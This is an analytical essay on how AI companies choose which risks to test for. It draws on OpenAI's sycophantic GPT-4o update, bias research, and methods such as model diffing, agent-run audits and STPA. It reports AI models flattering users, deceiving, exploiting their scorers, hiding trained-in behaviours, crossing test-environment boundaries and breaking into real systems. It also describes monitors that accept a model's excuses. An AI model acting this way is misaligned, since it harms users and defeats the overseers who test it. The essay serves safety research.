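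But a company's ability to measure a risk depends partly on whether it has tried. When Google added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, it told Axios that it had developed a new set of evaluations for it (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI, in its Frontier Governance Framework, still calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. OpenAI could be right, but both companies are addressing the same hazard.

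The companies set their thresholds for AI research by comparing models with human researchers and engineers. OpenAI's lower threshold is a model that helps as much as giving every researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic's is a model that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost. Abilities that occur together in people may not occur together in models, so a model might greatly accelerate research and still be unable to replace any one researcher.

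Both companies seem to have seen this, because each gives an alternative based on the pace of progress. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of that pace, so that one year brings as much progress as two used to, whether or not the model resembles an employee. If a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by 9, a year at double pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

The Frontier Governance Framework's definition of loss of control also uses human conduct as a template. It covers a model acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if conducted by a human", wording that closely follows California's law on frontier AI. Courts know how to apply such a standard, but a harmful act with no counterpart among those four crimes has to qualify in some other way.

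### The EU's duty to look further

The EU code goes further than the companies' voluntary policies by requiring companies to look beyond the four named risks. A company has to list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider what it knows about the model and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It then analyses the risks and decides which are systemic. The code's examples of what to consider include public mental health.

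This helps with the first step, because a company cannot excuse itself by saying that a hazard was not on the official list, but it helps less with the later steps. Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. A company could argue that a harmful behavior does not count if weaker models share it, even when the advanced model reaches far more people.

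The company itself also searches for additional risks, so the result depends heavily on what it can imagine, as with the exemption for "similarly safe or safer models". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as its public summary under the code, lists only the four risks that the code names. Perhaps OpenAI looked for others and found none that qualified, but the document doesn't list the candidates OpenAI considered and rejected, so outsiders can't tell how thorough the search was.

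### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing its current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

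In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the ratings had weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check.

The update then went through the usual checks. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the favourable user results, and later called the release the wrong decision.

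The Preparedness Framework would not have stopped it. The framework covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and this one mainly changed the model's manner. OpenAI has not published an assessment of sycophancy against its five criteria, but one would probably look something like this:

| Criterion | Help with making a known biological weapon | Sycophancy |
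|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Specialists know the stages | Clear path to harming one user, less clear for thousands |
| Measurable | Tests of knowledge and skill | Tests of how often the model flatters, but not of the resulting harm |
| Severe | One attack could kill thousands | Only when added up over many users |
| Net new | Yes, for people without expertise | People flatter too, but no person talks to hundreds of millions |
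| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes | Usually gradual, and the company can withdraw the model |

Sycophancy probably fails the last criterion and does not clearly meet the one on severity. Both criteria are reasonable for weapons, but neither accounts for how many people a minor fault could affect.

In the same April revision, OpenAI had dropped persuasion as a Tracked Category, on the grounds that it did not meet the new definition of severe harm. Keeping the category would probably have made no difference to the sycophancy, because tests of persuasion measure whether a model can change someone's mind, while a sycophantic model tells people that they were right all along.

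The frameworks that do list manipulation have a similar gap. Google's category concerns people who misuse a model to change beliefs on a large scale, and OpenAI's refers to the "strategic distortion of human behavior". Both categories are based on the familiar case of a propagandist. But nobody was using GPT-4o against its users in April 2025, and the model was not following a strategy in any obvious sense.

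In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group comes to roughly 560,000 people and the other two to roughly 1.2 million each.

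The figures show how many vulnerable people a change in ChatGPT's manner can reach within days. They do not show that ChatGPT caused their illness or despair. Many would have been ill or in despair anyway, and some may have got useful help.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, including personality, as possible grounds for blocking a release. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies on a targeted test had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. In October it expanded its standard safety tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm, to include emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, 97% of the updated model's answers passed OpenAI's automated grading, compared with 50% for the previous version.

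Tech Policy Press reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. The eight allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states.

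### Whether bias explains the omission

OpenAI already knew about sycophancy. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found it in five AI assistants, including OpenAI's, and traced it partly to training on human ratings, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. OpenAI later gave a very similar explanation for what had happened to GPT-4o. In February 2025, the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, already included a rule against sycophancy. In March, the company published research with MIT on emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

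The simplest version of the bias explanation, that nobody thought of the hazard because it was unfamiliar, is wrong, but a subtler version is still plausible. The testers noticed something but treated it as a matter of tone. Like the people who saw a red spade as a black one, they may have fitted it into the nearest category they had, which was taste. OpenAI also wrote that it had not fully appreciated how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. The company seems to have judged current use by an earlier pattern. All of this rests on a short account that OpenAI wrote a week after the event, when it was fairly comfortable to admit having underestimated the problem.

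Sycophancy was missing from both the Preparedness Framework and the ordinary tests a model had to pass before release.

Deliberate limits on scope explain the first omission well. OpenAI had written down a high bar for severity, and the same criteria kept nuclear weapons out of the Tracked Categories. Anthropic's policy likewise has no threshold for cyberattacks, although computer security is an old field and Anthropic's own models had broken into real systems. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this exclusion odd but understands the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough. Anthropic does include offensive cyber operations among the four priority risks in its legislative proposals. If companies simply listed familiar risks, they would have included both nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.

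The Model Spec prohibited sycophancy, but no required test checked whether a new model complied with the rule. The framework's scope does not explain this second omission, since a routine test does not have to concern thousands of deaths. The rule does not explain it by itself either, though it may have made the matter feel settled.

The difficulty of measuring sycophancy doesn't explain the missing test well. Researchers had published tests of sycophancy well before 2025, and OpenAI was reporting results from its own within four months of the withdrawal. Difficulty of measurement better explains why nobody had estimated the wider harm, which builds up over long conversations with people whose lives the company can't see.

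The role of commercial pressure is harder to assess. The company released the update despite some testers' doubts because users liked it. It may not have knowingly traded safety for popularity, since a company that watches its user ratings will catch most faults, which annoy customers, but can miss flattery, which raises the ratings. The quick withdrawal does not settle the question, because the update was by then attracting bad publicity, and a company worried only about its reputation would also have withdrawn it.

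The most plausible account is probably that scope kept sycophancy out of the framework, and that a mistaken heading and good user ratings kept it from blocking the release. But the public record fits several other mixtures about as well. Internal records would help most, particularly any list of hazards that staff proposed and managers rejected, with the reasons they gave at the time:

- If bias was the main cause, the records should show staff treating the problem as one of style, or never raising it as a safety matter.
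- If scope was, they should show someone weighing it against the severity bar and assigning it to another team with the power to stop a release.
- If measurement was, they should show people trying to build a test and failing.
- If commercial pressure was, they should show a workable test that managers declined to require because of its effect on growth or the release date.

The state lawsuits may bring some of these records to light, if they get as far as the exchange of evidence.

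An experiment could test for bias more directly by giving risk specialists written descriptions of hazards that match in severity, likelihood and ease of measurement, and mentioning a historical precedent in only half of them. If specialists add the hazards with a precedent to their list more often, familiarity is affecting their judgement. Gilovich ran a similar test on his students with the imaginary crisis, but nobody seems to have tried it with the people who write safety frameworks.

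An easier study would compare the companies' existing lists. Independent raters could score many hazards for familiarity, severity, ease of measurement and cost to fix, and researchers could then test which scores best predict what the companies list. This would be less informative, though, because there are only a few companies, each lists only a handful of hazards, and they copy one another.

### The case for a short list

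Developers defend short lists of risks as a way to concentrate effort. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* promises a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its most rigorous procedures for critical threats. Anthropic wants its policy to focus on the risks it considers most important, and handles other legal duties in separate documents. According to Fortune (2025), some outside specialists welcomed the clearer categories in OpenAI's 2025 changes and the new attention to models that evade safeguards, while others had concerns.

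Full treatment of a risk takes substantial resources. A thorough biological assessment can involve laboratory studies and outside specialists. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring for dangerous behaviour uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

False alarms are a further cost. Suppose a company tests for each hazard separately, and each test wrongly raises an alarm for 5% of safe models. If the tests are independent, the chance that a safe model sets off at least one alarm is

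1 − 0.95^n

where n is the number of hazards. With four hazards this is about 19%. With 100 it is over 99%, so nearly every release would bring a false alarm and staff would soon learn to explain alarms away. The company could make each test harder to set off, but then it would miss more real problems. Kent made much the same point about an agency that always predicts the worst.

A long list can also make its most important items easy to miss. If a framework gave equal space to engineered pandemics and irritating chatbots, executives with only an afternoon to review a release might spend it on the chatbots. Some hazards are also so vague that no test result would count for or against them, so reviewers would learn little from testing for them.

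These are good arguments against giving every hazard the full treatment, but weaker ones against looking at more hazards briefly, which takes far less work. The companies have already moved some way in this direction. OpenAI uses its Research Categories to keep studying hazards that no one can yet measure properly. In April 2026 Google introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" for significant risks below its critical thresholds, with safeguards proportionate to the risk, though so far it has not set any of these levels for manipulation.

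A routine test and someone with the authority to delay the release would probably have been enough to deal with sycophancy, and OpenAI later adopted roughly that arrangement without adding sycophancy to the Preparedness Framework. This supports the developers' view that a severe-risk framework need not contain everything. It also means that a short list is safe only if ordinary tests catch the risks it leaves out, and companies publish much less about how they choose those tests.

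## Methods for correcting the bias and how well they work

Ordinary tests catch only what someone thought to test for, so the people who choose them need a way to notice when a familiar case has limited what they consider. Warning them about the bias is the easiest remedy, but it seems to do very little.

### Warnings and imagination

Heuer (CIA, 1999) summarised the evidence on whether warning people about hindsight bias helps them correct it. In one experiment, psychologists gave people a 150-word account of the 1814 struggle between the British and the Gurkhas and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Across six such experiments with 547 people, knowing an outcome roughly doubled how likely it seemed. The psychologists also told one group about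 the bias and asked its members to compensate for it, but they could not.

The participants were students judging past events, and hindsight bias is a different error from mirror-imaging. Some later training has worked better. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues reported that one session with a computer game reduced several biases by at least 30% immediately and by at least 20% two months or more later. One of these was the tendency to assume that others share one's views, which is close to mirror-imaging. Unlike a briefing, the game made players practise and showed them their mistakes. But the researchers measured success with questionnaires, so the benefit might not carry over to forecasts about an AI system.

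Another common piece of advice is to imagine the other side's point of view, as Kent's critics urged him to do. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments on whether this makes people more accurate. Of the 336 people they surveyed, 68% expected it to.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers' emotions from their faces, eyes or posture, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. The researchers told some participants to imagine the other person's perspective and gave others no special instructions. Those told to do so were less accurate overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In nine more experiments, people predicted the tastes and opinions of others they had met or knew well, including their spouses. Imagining the other person's perspective again didn't make them more accurate, and on one of three measures it made them slightly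 less accurate.

Eyal and colleagues think that imagining someone else's view can make people rely less on their own, but that what they use instead is no more accurate. The mock Kremlin staff that Kent described had the same problem.

The last experiment compared imagining with asking. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, and others spent five minutes asking for their partner's opinions:

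| Preparation | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No special method | 1.46 | 4.9 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 1.71 | 4.0 |
| Asking about half the statements | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.4 to 7.4 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 |

Asking helped only with the statements the couples had discussed. People also seemed not to notice how much it had helped, since their confidence ratings hardly differed between the methods.

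In *Role Thinking* (2011), forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong asked people to predict decisions in nine real conflicts between groups by thinking about how each side would see the situation. Naval postgraduate students, whom they counted as experts, were right 31% of the time and second-year students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. But when groups of students acted out the roles and dealt with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

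Expertise in strategy did not help either. Knowledge at Wharton reports that in an earlier test on five conflicts, 21 game theorists were right 28% of the time, compared with 61% for students who played the roles.

Acting out a conflict probably works because the players respond to moves that nobody would have thought of alone. But in those exercises people play other people, whereas someone who plays an AI model in a workshop brings human habits to the role, so the exercise could strengthen the bias it was meant to correct.

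### What it means to ask a model

A developer can easily question a model, but the couples succeeded by asking about opinions, which people can usually report. Eyal and colleagues note that people's reports are less reliable when they try to explain their own mental processes, and investigators want explanations of this kind from a model after an incident. Claude Opus 4.7's stated reasons predicted fairly well what would stop it, while Mythos 5's predicted this poorly.

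The developer can therefore come closest to asking the model by putting it in the situation and watching what it does, or by using resampling to find out which evidence changes its actions. This is also better than role-playing, because the developer tests the actual model instead of a person pretending to be one.

But a developer who tests a model, like a person who questions a partner, learns mainly about the matter covered. The couples learned nothing useful about the statements they skipped, because Eyal and colleagues had deliberately chosen unrelated opinions. If a model's tendencies are similarly unrelated, testing one will not help predict another. Developers still need a way to decide which situations to test.

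### Comparing with more than one case

People will keep using analogies, so some researchers have tried to help them do it better. The most common mistake is relying on a single analogy. *Bias Busters*, an article in McKinsey Quarterly, describes the head of a major film studio who said he typically used one comparable film to forecast a new film's revenue and had never used more than two.

Green and Armstrong (2007) tested a stricter procedure in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. An administrator describes the situation to several experts. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, notes how each is like and unlike the new situation, and rates its similarity from 0 to 10. The expert also matches each case's outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the new situation. The administrator then applies a rule chosen in advance, such as forecasting the outcome matched to the highest-rated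 case.

When forecasting eight conflicts, experts using unaided judgment were right 32% of the time, and those using this procedure were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% when an expert could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one, though that figure is based on only 23 forecasts. An earlier version of the paper, Green and Armstrong (2004), also reports that experts sometimes made predictions that contradicted their own cases. Those predictions were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

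Neither long experience in managing conflicts nor discussing the forecasts with colleagues improved them. The gain of 14 points may be partly due to who took part, since Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They also put experts who could think of no similar case in the unaided-judgment group, although those experts did slightly better than the rest of the group.

The method can also make a biased choice of cases look scientific. Green and Armstrong later applied it to what they called the global warming alarm, using 26 earlier alarms as their cases. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, checked the two he knew something about. Green and Armstrong had coded the warning that radon gas in homes causes lung cancer as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. They had not coded any of the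 26 forecasts as accurate, as one reader pointed out, so the method could only have predicted another false alarm.

A related method uses all the cases and gives the more similar ones more weight. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that a broad set of comparable cases served private-equity investors better than a few familiar ones. In a second study, on film revenues, forecasts that drew on ratings of similarity beat standard statistical models. The forecast is a weighted average:

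forecast = (s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …) / (s₁ + s₂ + …)

Here r is the result in each earlier case and s is its similarity to the new one.

Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, recommend comparing a decision with past cases, especially when decision-makers do not know what causes success. AI developers often do not know this. But it is hard to tell which similarities matter without some idea of the cause.

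Suppose a developer wants to predict how often a new model will cross the boundary of its test environment when it can't otherwise finish a programming task. The model is a successor to Claude Mythos 5.1, but its training, like that of Mythos 5, left out the tasks that teach a model to accept failure. The rates for the four Claude models below come from Anthropic. The rate for a human programmer and all the similarity ratings are invented.

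| Earlier case | Crossed the boundary | Overall similarity | Similarity in the suspected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% | 9 | 3 |
| Opus 5 | 15% | 6 | 4 |
| Mythos 5 | 59% | 5 | 9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 3 | 4 |
| Careful human programmer | 1% | 2 | 1 |

The forecast is about 24% (597 ÷ 25) with the overall ratings and about 42% (872 ÷ 21) with the ratings for the suspected cause. Using only the closest case makes the forecast even more sensitive to the choice of ratings, giving 0% with one set and 59% with the other.

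The table shows the developer what the disagreement is about, but determining which ratings are right requires Hesse's test of shared causes rather than arithmetic. Someone who had looked only at Mythos 5.1 would have seen no reason to run that test.

Nobody seems to have checked whether either method improves forecasts about AI models. Both were tried in fields where people make the decisions in new cases, as they did in earlier ones. Both methods also start from a question someone has already asked, so they are better for judging a known hazard than finding a new one.

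### Imagining that the forecast has failed

Heuer proposed two exercises for people who are stuck in one way of seeing a problem. In "thinking backwards", analysts assume that an event they do not expect has happened. They work out what must have happened a few months earlier to make it possible, then what must have come before that, until they reach the present. In the "crystal ball" exercise, they imagine that a perfect source has told them one of their assumptions is false, and explain how that could be.

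Assuming that a surprising outcome has happened makes people explain how it could happen before they dismiss it as unlikely. Before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI's staff could have assumed that the new version would pass every test but have to be withdrawn within a week. One natural explanation would have been that the tests had missed something users liked. Kent's analysts could have assumed that Soviet missiles were in Cuba and asked what Khrushchev must have believed about the American reaction.

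There is some evidence that imagining a plan has already failed helps people think of reasons it might fail. In experiments by Deborah Mitchell and colleagues in 1989, people gave fuller explanations of an event when they treated it as certain. Whether the event was in the past or the future mattered much less. In a 2010 study, Beth Veinott and colleagues asked students to evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. Students who imagined that the plan had failed and explained why lost more confidence in it than those who listed its faults. But lower confidence is useful only if the plan deserves it, and the study did not measure whether the students found the faults that mattered.

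Intelligence agencies now teach many such exercises as "structured analytic techniques", partly because analysts' earlier methods were poor. The CIA's *Analytic Culture in the US Intelligence Community* (2005), a study based on hundreds of interviews, found no standard method of analysis. According to its foreword, analysts most often did a little brainstorming based on earlier analysis, which favoured the views they already held.

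The best-known technique is Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists several explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. In principle, this stops the analyst from collecting support for their first idea.

Controlled tests have been disappointing. In 2018, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami reported on 50 intelligence analysts who estimated probabilities in a problem with a correct answer. Some had just learned the technique, and those who used it were slightly less accurate than those who did not. A companion paper in 2019 found that the trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and that the evidence on whether the technique reduced bias was mixed. Another 2019 study, by Martha Whitesmith, found no significant reduction in confirmation bias, the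 tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

Mandel's team did cut the average error by 61% by adjusting each analyst's probabilities so that they added up correctly, then averaging the analysts' answers. A company could do the same with its specialists' forecasts at almost no cost. But averaging will not help if all the specialists have the same familiar case in mind.

Some of these exercises may still be useful despite the null results. The studies were small, and they gave people a fixed set of explanations to choose from, whereas with AI hazards the right explanation is often not on the list. Thinking backwards is meant for that problem, but no controlled study seems to have tested whether it helps people find hazards that later turn out to be real. It is probably worth doing anyway, since it takes only an afternoon.

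### Comparing two models for unexpected differences

Other methods start from the system itself and partly automate the search. In *model diffing*, researchers compare two models without deciding in advance which differences to look for. They can give both models the same large set of prompts and have a third model describe how the answers differ. They can also compare the models' internal activity, which is how OpenAI found the "toxic persona" in its misaligned versions of GPT-4o.

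Early in 2026, researchers working with Anthropic extended the internal comparison to models with different designs. They trained a *crosscoder*, a network that describes the activity of two models with one list of recurring patterns, some shared and some found in only one model. They then read the text that activated each model-specific pattern, and strengthened or suppressed the pattern to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

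The comparison found a pattern for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party in two Chinese models, one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in an open model from OpenAI. The researchers had not set the method to look for any of these. But someone who knew where each model came from might have guessed the first two, so the results are better evidence that the method works than that it finds patterns people wouldn't expect.

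In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues compared models before and after extra training on a narrow subject. The difference in internal activity revealed the subject, even when the models were processing unrelated text. An AI agent with access to these differences identified the purpose of the training much more often than one that could only talk to the model. But the traces were weaker when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data, so the method may work less well on models trained in the ordinary way.

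This method would suit cases like the GPT-4o update, where a developer has changed a model slightly and wants to know what else changed. Its main weakness is that it treats the older model as the standard, so it misses flattery if both models flatter their users equally. Two models also differ in thousands of ways, and someone has to decide which differences matter, as OpenAI's testers had to with GPT-4o.

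### Open-ended auditing by AI agents

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that lets one language model audit another. A researcher gives the auditing model a short instruction, for example to check whether the other model will deceive its operator. The auditing model then invents a scenario, plays the users, simulates the software tools and changes its approach as the conversation goes on. A third model scores the transcripts so that people can read the worst ones first.

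In a first trial, Anthropic used 111 such instructions on 14 leading models and found deception, among other problems. Some models also tried to report their employer for things a person would see at once were harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets. Anthropic's researchers suspected that the models were responding more to the pattern of a familiar story than to actual harm. Few people would have thought to test whether models report harmless acts.

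Measuring how much such audits miss is harder, because nobody has a full list of a real model's faults. Researchers therefore plant a fault and see whether an auditor finds it. In March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams of people to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's internals or training data, failed. That July, the company reported that an AI agent investigating the same model succeeded in about 13% of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%.

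*AuditBench*, from early 2026, uses 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that researchers trained it not to admit to. Tools that produced good evidence on their own often failed to help the auditing agent, which did not always use that evidence well. The most effective tools used other models to generate a wide variety of prompts. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a good score on one kind of model does not guarantee a good score on another.

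An auditor that is itself a language model learned from human text what a misbehaving AI looks like, so it may write scenarios about blackmail and secret plots more readily than scenarios about a broken exercise with no permitted solution. The model that scores the transcripts can have the same bias, or it can treat an excuse as valid, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5's reasoning about a simulation. People usually choose the starting instructions, and they also chose all the planted faults, so a high score does not show that an auditor can find faults its makers did not think of.

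The model under audit may also detect that the scenario is artificial. A developer can reduce some of these problems by using auditors from different companies, giving some of them no specific goal, and having people read a random sample of transcripts as well as the worst-scoring ones.

### Hazard analysis from the structure of the system

Engineers have long looked for hazards in aircraft and power stations before an accident happens. One of their methods is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information the controllers get back. They check each control action for four ways it could be dangerous. Finally, they work out what could cause each dangerous action.

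The second and third steps can be tried on Anthropic's 2026 hacking exercises. One control action is that staff stop a run when a model reaches a real system:

| Way the action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | Staff do not know that the exercise is connected to the internet |
| Someone takes it at a dangerous moment | Staff stop the model halfway through a change to a real company's system |
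| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The alarm comes after outside systems have run the malicious package |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Staff block the network, then unblock it while the model is still running |

This is easy to write in hindsight, but someone could have filled in the first row without guessing what the model wanted or believed. They only needed to ask how staff would know that the network was isolated, and the answer was that staff had relied on the settings being right.

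In 2025, Simon Mylius applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a published safety case. The safety case was a structured argument that a developer could safely use an AI agent internally even if the agent was working against the developer. Mylius found possible causes of failure that a less systematic analysis might have missed, and suggested using STPA to check the coverage of existing tests and thresholds. He only demonstrated the method on paper, so the study does not show how many of these failures would have occurred.

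Better evidence comes from outside AI. Leveson describes a comparison in which specialists applied several methods to the design of a real nuclear plant. Only STPA found a scenario that had already happened at the plant and that the organisers had kept from the analysts. This is the right kind of test, but it is a single case reported by Leveson, who invented STPA. Researchers could run a similar test for AI by giving analysts the set-up of an exercise that went wrong, withholding the outcome, and checking which methods help them predict it.

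STPA still depends on what people put into it. If nobody lists emotional dependence among the losses, analysts will not look for ways the system could cause it. The diagram shows only the connections people know about, and in July nobody knew about the dangerous one. Mirror-imaging can also return in the last step, where analysts often explain a bad action by a controller's mistaken belief about the situation. That is usually sensible for a pilot, but for Mythos 5 it would have led to the explanation that Anthropic later withdrew.

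### Adding a test after each incident

The most common response to a surprising failure is to write a test for it. OpenAI did this after its models broke into Hugging Face, and after it released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users. Such tests are worth having because the same failure can return in a later model. And since the failure has already happened, nobody has to argue about whether it is plausible.

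People may wrongly expect the next incident to resemble the last one. GPT-6 Astra passed the test that OpenAI wrote after the Hugging Face break-in but did badly in AISI's simulated challenges, and training KataGo against one ring attack did not stop new ones. If developers also train a model on the test or on close copies of it, a good score may show only that the model has learned that one situation.

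Hindsight also makes the cause of an incident seem obvious, so people may conclude that they would recognise the next one. The CIA chapter suggests that anyone reviewing a failure should ask whether the opposite outcome would have seemed just as predictable. After a model attacks a real company, for instance, reviewers could ask whether they would have been surprised if the model had stopped instead. If not, the warning signs were probably weaker than they now appear.

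A company can learn more from an incident by testing the model on variations that each change one feature. After a hacking exercise goes wrong, it can test the model with an accounting task that has no honest solution, a victim inside the company instead of outside, or a rule against spending money instead of a network boundary. It should keep some of these variations from the people who train the model. The narrow test was enough if the model fails only when the details match the original incident, but if it fails across the whole set, the cause is broader than it first appeared.

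There is also a rough way to estimate how often the next surprise will be of a new kind. I. J. Good published it in 1953, developing an idea of Alan Turing's:

chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total incidents

Suppose a company has recorded 12 incidents. One kind has happened three times, and nine others have happened once each. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, so tests for all ten known kinds would probably miss it. If the 12 incidents were four kinds that had each happened three times, the estimate would be zero. With so few incidents, that would mean only that a repeat is much more likely than a new kind.

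The formula assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones, and a new model or a new use can easily make that false. The company should also count failures that its tests catch before release, or successful tests will make repeats look rarer than they are. The result also depends on which incidents are counted as the same kind. Someone who files every incident under "the model thought it was a game" will find very few new kinds, however much the incidents differ.
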